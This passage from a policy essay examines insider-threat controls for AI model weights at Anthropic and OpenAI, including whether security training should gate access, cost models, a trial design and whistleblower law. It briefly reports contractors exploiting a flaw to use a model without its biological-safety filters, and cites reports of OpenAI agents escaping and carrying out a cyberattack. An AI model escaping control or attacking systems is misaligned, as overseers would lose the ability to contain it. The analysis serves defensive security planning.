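Readers of the policy disagreed about whom the exclusion of "insiders" covered. Other companies own data centres that run Anthropic's models, and some of their employees can reach the machines. Critics argued that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors, which would mean Anthropic had promised to protect the weights even from a cloud company's staff. A defender of the policy replied that the word meant anyone with authorised access to the weights, regardless of employer, and that people who could only reach the machines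 were still among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop.

CISA's definition of an insider fits the defender's reading better, because it depends on authorised access and not on who pays the person. The footnote did not fit that reading well, because it referred to access to the "systems that process model weights", which a technician could have without permission to touch the weights. The dispute also matters for training, because a developer can require its own staff to take a course but can require this of a cloud company's technicians only through a contract.

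### How staff get access at Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3, noting that many of the measures were already in place. It planned to replace standing, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access. An employee requesting access would have to confirm their identity with a hardware device, give a justification and obtain another employee's approval. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights.

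These plans included education about insider risk and a programme to encourage staff to report concerns, but they did not make the education a condition of access. The justification and approval they required resemble the measures the FBI introduced for searches of its surveillance data, which probably contributed to the fall in violations there. The FBI also required users to keep their training up to date.

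Anthropic also planned to place fake weights on its systems to catch people looking for something to steal. RAND recommends the same trap at SL3 but notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective. The traps work only on people who do not know about them, so a security course cannot describe them in detail.

### The current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer distinguishes between basic and sophisticated insiders and does not mention security training for staff. Anthropic may still provide this training, since the new policy generally leaves out detailed lists of controls, which Anthropic had come to consider too rigid.

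Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, but does not specify whether they now cover employees with access to the weights. The original standard excluded those employees, so Anthropic could keep this promise without covering them.

Separate recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. They apply to AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Developers of such AI should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get much help from it in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong internal restrictions or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But it does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally, because it believes that safety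 depends on what all developers do.

Anthropic itself plans to rely on monitoring at that stage. It intends to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by staff and by AI systems. If this works, Anthropic could detect a theft in progress, whereas the FBI's reviewers examine searches only afterwards.

The July version also narrowed access to Anthropic's unredacted risk reports. Anthropic had previously promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and gives everyone else a version with minimal redactions. It cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. The change applies the principle of least privilege by reducing the number of people who see the information, and it adds no training for those who still do.

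### Wide access at OpenAI

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The report, which NDTV carried after the arrest over the recording device, describes the company's access controls but not its training. Employees had raised concerns about security since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

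Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI had a shared code repository and kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The size and complexity of the code may once have put off some thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed.

OpenAI maintains that the shared repository contains no weights. If so, the wide access exposed only research secrets, but Ding's case shows that such secrets are still worth stealing. A training requirement that applied only to weight access would miss people who can read the code but not the weights.

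Wide access also makes each employee's account more useful to an outsider. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI. The company said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to all its staff. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through those accounts they reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked them and took steps to prevent similar attacks.

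OpenAI's reported response has been mainly technical. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI also said that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which staff had often modified without a review. These changes could limit what careless and dishonest employees can do. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, doubted that AI companies would slow down for the sake of security, because competition makes speed more important to them.

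### Contractors who misused models

A case at Anthropic shows that people can misuse a model without access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models for things outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

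The contractors did not take any weights or reach customer data. Anthropic learned of the route only from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it the same day, but it had been open for several weeks. The article does not report what training the contractors had received. They had to exploit a flaw to get the key, so they probably knew they were going beyond what Anthropic had allowed.

Requiring security training for access to model weights would not have affected these contractors, since their work did not involve the weights. Requiring it for every contractor who uses the models would have, but that rule would cover far more people, most of them employed by other companies. Anthropic could fix the flaw without relying on any contractors.

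### What the rules require

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the companies' own policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The law explicitly covers theft by people inside the company. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027. Neither law prescribes a training course for staff who handle weights. But if a developer's published framework made training a condition of access, regulators could hold the developer to that requirement.

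The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security calls for measures against insider threats, including training in recognising and reporting them, and background checks on people who have, or could get, access to unreleased weights. The code treats the training as a way to raise awareness and does not require people to complete it before they get access.

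In 2025 NIST also began adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. If the adapted versions leave AT-3 unchanged, each developer will still decide which staff must complete training before getting access.

### What the companies keep private

Anthropic's policy does not state how many employees can access the weights. The company's closest statement is its 2025 remark that a "relatively small number" might be capable of stealing a model. OpenAI told Reuters that strict controls protect its most sensitive code, but the Reuters article does not state how many people have access to it. These sources therefore do not show whether either company meets RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people.

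The content of the training is just as unclear. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned passwords and system configuration, and its earlier plans mentioned insider risk. Neither document describes how long the courses last, whether they end in a test or what happens to someone who misses a course. An employer may also have an unpublished rule that staff must complete training before they get access, so the lack of a public rule is not evidence that none exists.

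Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people with access to decide whom to approach, and a thief could use a detailed account of the monitoring to avoid it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for describing its planned controls only in general terms. The section on model weight security in one of its public risk reports is less than a page long.

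Developers could publish, with much less risk, whether training must come before access and what share of the people with access have completed it. Outside reviewers could also check these facts without revealing anyone's name. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. Because the policy does not contain a training rule, the reviewers have none to check.

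## Whether access to model weights should depend on training

An AI developer could make training a condition of access to model weights with little more than a short course and a check in the software that grants access. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the developer's aim, because there is some reason to expect it to reduce mistakes but very little to expect it to reduce theft.

### The case for a gate

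Requiring security training for access to model weights costs little. A yearly one-hour course for 500 people takes 500 working hours, or $100,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. By comparison, RAND gives the reported cost of training GPT-4 as $78 million.

People who handle weights also work under rules that a new engineer could not guess. They may have to use one interface and avoid another, or ask a colleague before making a copy. Some rules limit what they can discuss. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its offices and systems much like an employee's. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR but not to discuss model architectures. An engineer who had missed that rule could break it while trying to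 be helpful.

Training improves knowledge most, and a course on model weights would teach people things they don't know. That is a reason to expect more from it than from phishing training, which mostly tells people what they already know.

A training record also makes it harder for people to claim they didn't know a rule, as the FBI found when it judged careless searches. It can protect staff too, because a developer will find it harder to justify dismissing someone for breaking a rule it never taught.

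Finally, a training requirement forces the developer to keep a list of who has access, since it cannot check the training of people it has not identified. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA tried to reduce its number of privileged users, who have more access than normal work requires. The technology site Motherboard reported that the agency could not tell auditors how many there had been before or after the cut, and that the number then kept rising. The NSA also cancelled all permissions to move data on removable drives and made staff reapply. If training expired every year, that reset would happen automatically.

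### The case against a gate

An engineer who has decided to steal the weights can pass the test and steal them anyway, just as Jack Teixeira kept leaking after his training and two warnings.

Requiring training could also make the weights seem better protected than they are. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere, yet a completion rate of 100% looks reassuring in a report to the board. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project points out that state laws make developers publish their safety practices without setting a minimum quality for them. A developer could therefore publish a training rule and follow it perfectly while the weights remained easy to copy, and the law would not necessarily expose the problem.

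Requiring training for access to the weights may also restrict the wrong thing. Researchers often test internal models that lack the safeguards of the public versions, and Transformer describes the worry that a malicious employee could use such a model for a cyberattack. That employee would not need access to the weights. Staff training also does not cover AI agents that have access.

Engineers who find the course pointless may take the security team's other requests less seriously. A lapsed certificate could also lock out the only person able to fix a failure overnight. The electricity grid's training rule has an exception for emergencies, and a developer could similarly allow temporary access with a colleague watching.

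Supporters can answer that nobody proposes required training as the only defence, and that misleading reports to the board are a problem with the reports themselves. Opponents can answer that the developer doesn't need a course to get a list of who has access. It could cancel everyone's access, make them reapply with a reason, and have them sign a page of rules. The signature would also remove most of the excuse that they didn't know the rules. But people sign pages without reading them, and a practical test would at least show that they could apply the rules on the day they took it.

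The disagreement is therefore about what a training course adds to a list, a page of rules and a signature, which none of the experiments on training or honesty pledges measured.

### Five hundred people and three measures

Invented numbers can help compare making access depend on training with the alternatives. Suppose that 500 people have access to the weights and that, each year, every 100 of them make 4 mistakes that endanger the weights, bend rules to get work done 6 times, and steal a copy 0.1 times. The theft rate is probably far too high, but a lower one would reduce all the theft figures below proportionally.

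Suppose also that requiring training before access prevents 20% of the mistakes, 10% of the rule-bending and 2% of the thefts. The first figure is higher than the phishing trials would suggest, because the course would teach unfamiliar rules.

The first alternative is to cut the access list to 50 people, who behave as before. The second is to require two people to approve any copy. We assume that half of the mistakes and half of the rule-bending involve copying, and that the second person stops half of those cases. We also assume that the second person stops 80% of thefts, and that the other thieves deceive the approver or get around the rule.

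| Measure | Mistakes a year | Rule-bending a year | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Training gate | 16 | 27 | 0.49 |
| List cut to 50 people | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Two people approve any copy | 15 | 22.5 | 0.1 |
| Shorter list and two approvals | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.01 |
| All three | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.0098 |

On these assumptions, the training requirement prevents seven mistakes and shortcuts a year. Over a hundred years, it prevents only one theft, while the shorter access list prevents 45 and the second approval prevents 40. The training requirement would have to prevent 80% of thefts to match the second approval and 90% to match the shorter list. Only the hospital warning trial found an effect that large, and it measured repeat snooping after a warning, not theft after a course.

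The shorter list looks better in the table than it would be in practice. The remaining 50 people would take over some of their colleagues' work, and might make three times as many mistakes each. That would mean 6 mistakes and 9 cases of rule-bending, still well below the figures for the gate. Some would-be thieves who lost their access might get at the weights through a colleague. If a fifth of them did, the number of thefts would be:

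0.05 + (0.45 × 0.2) = 0.14 a year

The larger harm would be to research, since 450 people would lose direct access to the weights. RAND's experts were divided on this step. They agreed more on which measures a developer needs than on which contribute most to security.

The two-person rule depends on enforcement. The NSA adopted one for its data centres after Snowden's leaks, but in 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General found it was only partly in place. Auditors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. If poor enforcement meant the second approval stopped only 30% of thefts, there would be 0.35 thefts a year, still fewer than with the gate.

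None of this makes the gate a waste of money. Preventing 0.01 thefts a year would be worth $780,000 if a stolen model cost the developer as much as GPT-4 reportedly cost to train:

0.01 × $78 million = $780,000

That is almost eight times the assumed cost of the course. But if the true theft rate were a tenth of the assumed rate, the benefit would be $78,000, less than the course costs. The case for requiring the course for access would then depend on the mistakes and shortcuts it prevented. If the course had no effect on theft, the benefit from preventing theft would be zero.

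The measures also work better together. A second approver is useful only if they know what to check and feel able to refuse, and a course can teach both. If access were cut to 50 people, the course would take them only 50 hours a year between them.

### The gate that the evidence would favour

Suppose an engineer needs to copy the weights for an experiment. When they request access, the software opens a course, perhaps fifteen minutes long, that covers only the rules for their role. The course lists the forbidden acts, such as lending a credential or moving a file to a personal device, and explains approved ways to do the same work.

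The engineer then practises in a copy of the system that contains no real weights. They have to make an approved transfer, turn down a colleague who wants to skip the second approval, and report a suspicious request. If they pass, they get access immediately. It ends automatically when the experiment is over, or after a fixed period such as 90 days. To renew it, they must show they still need it.

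After that, the protection comes mainly from the logs. If the engineer does something outside the approved task, they get a message the same day describing exactly what they did. The software also has to block large transfers automatically, because a message sent after a theft is too late. The FBI's switch to excluding surveillance data from searches by default suggests a further safeguard, which is to keep the full weights out of reach unless a task specifically requires them.

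Experiments have tested some of these features, though none of them on people who handle model weights.

| Feature | How well tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Logs with prompt warnings | Tested on hospital staff | Far fewer repeat offences, but no measure of first offences |
| Naming the forbidden act | Tested indirectly | Honesty oaths that did so tended to work better, with small sums at stake |
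| Training just before access | Tested indirectly | An oath taken just before the temptation worked slightly better than an earlier one |
| Practical exercises | Tested on phishing | A course that gave half the trained staff exercises did not significantly reduce clicks |
| Short course | Only plausible | Staff complain about long, generic courses, but preferences are not results |
| Automatic expiry | Only plausible | It removes access that nobody renews, but its effect on misuse is unknown |
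| No exemption for executives | Only plausible | No experiment compared rules with and without exemptions |

The phishing result is a reason for caution about practical exercises, but spotting a phishing email depends on paying attention in a busy inbox. Practising a transfer is closer to learning a procedure, so exercises could be more useful for transfers.

Executives should have to meet the same conditions because a thief can do as much with a chief executive's account as with an engineer's. Executives are also busy, and staff find it hard to refuse them. An executive who doesn't need the weights can avoid the course by giving up access, which would be better anyway.

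### What the course must say about whistleblowing

People who work with the weights may be among the first to notice that a model is dangerous, and a course that covers only secrecy could discourage them from lawfully reporting the danger. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how badly a company and its staff can disagree about what the rules allow.

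Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI suspected Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang of leaking secrets about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to the report, OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company reportedly dismissed all three a week later.

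OpenAI said that three safety researchers it had fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, but gave no details. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

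The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, they reported different reasons for their dismissals:

- Korbak said the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports.
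- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says the company had authorised him to talk to the researcher it suspected.
- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and, she says, did not act when she asked the company to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

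OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a joint letter in which the three researchers wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

The public accounts do not show who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed the further breach. If the researchers knowingly leaked secrets, a course would probably not have stopped them. If they acted in good faith, a written rule about which apps they could use with auditors, and which subjects to avoid, might have prevented the dispute. Their letter, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, made a similar suggestion, asking OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations,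 "so that no one has to guess". Wang's account also supports automatic expiry, which would have ended her access to the inbox once she stopped renewing it.

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

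A course for people with access to weights should therefore explain what the law protects. California's SB 53 added a section to the state's labour code (reproduced by FindLaw) that forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's transparency rules for frontier AI. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another protected employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A developer can meet the law's notice requirement by sending these employees a written notice every year and having each acknowledge it, which could be done as part of a yearly course.

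The course also has to explain the gaps in whistleblower protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether this includes everyone who works on information security. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law, and contractors generally have no protection under these rules. A federal bill would cover contractors, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

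Contractors, like anyone else, are not liable under federal trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (U.S. Code, 2021). Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors and consultants. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access to files. The course could advise an engineer to describe the problem to an official or a lawyer rather than copy the weights as evidence.

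OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report concerns to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. But it treats unauthorised disclosure to other outsiders, and the use of unauthorised communication channels, as misconduct. An employee might therefore face discipline for telling a private safety group the same confidential details they could report to Congress.

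That distinction is easy to miss, even in a good policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the campaign group AIWI, calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies. The practical test could require employees to identify which disclosures the law or the company's policy protects, using cases such as a call to a regulator, a Signal message to an auditor and a conversation with a journalist.

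### Testing a gate by lot

A developer with several hundred people who already have access to the weights could test a training requirement by phasing it in. It would draw lots to decide which teams must meet the requirement from January and which from a year later. The later teams would keep their access under the old rules until then, so both groups would have the same opportunities for misuse. Drawing lots by team is better than by person because trained people tell their colleagues what they have learned.

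The logging, approvals and warnings would have to be the same for both groups, and whoever classifies the incidents should not know which teams have had the training. The developer should also count the people who give up their access to avoid the course.

The difficulty is the number of people. For the usual standard of 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial that assigns individuals needs roughly:

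people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who misuse their access without the training requirement, and p₂ is the share who do so with it. To detect a fall in misuse from 1% to 0.5% a year, each group would need about 4,700 people. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would require about 47,000 per group, far more people than any developer should give access to its weights. The trial therefore cannot use theft itself as its outcome.

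The trial would need a more common outcome, which staged tests can provide. For example, the security team could send each person a request to approve a copy that lacks the required paperwork. If 40% of untrained people approved it and 28% of trained people did, about 240 people per group would be enough. But members of a team tend to behave alike, so each additional person from the same team adds less information. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the number rises by a factor of:

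1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

That makes about 350 people per group, or 700 in all, more than the developer in the example has. A developer that had already cut its list to 50 could detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 40% to 8%, even if it assigned people individually. Several developers could get enough people by running the same trial and pooling the results, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum.

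Staff may learn to recognise staged tests, as they do with simulated phishing. The developer could vary the requests and also use the logs to compare ordinary breaches by trained and untrained teams, such as shared credentials or files in the wrong place. If the trained teams did no better on either measure in a large enough trial, the developer could drop the course and keep the list.
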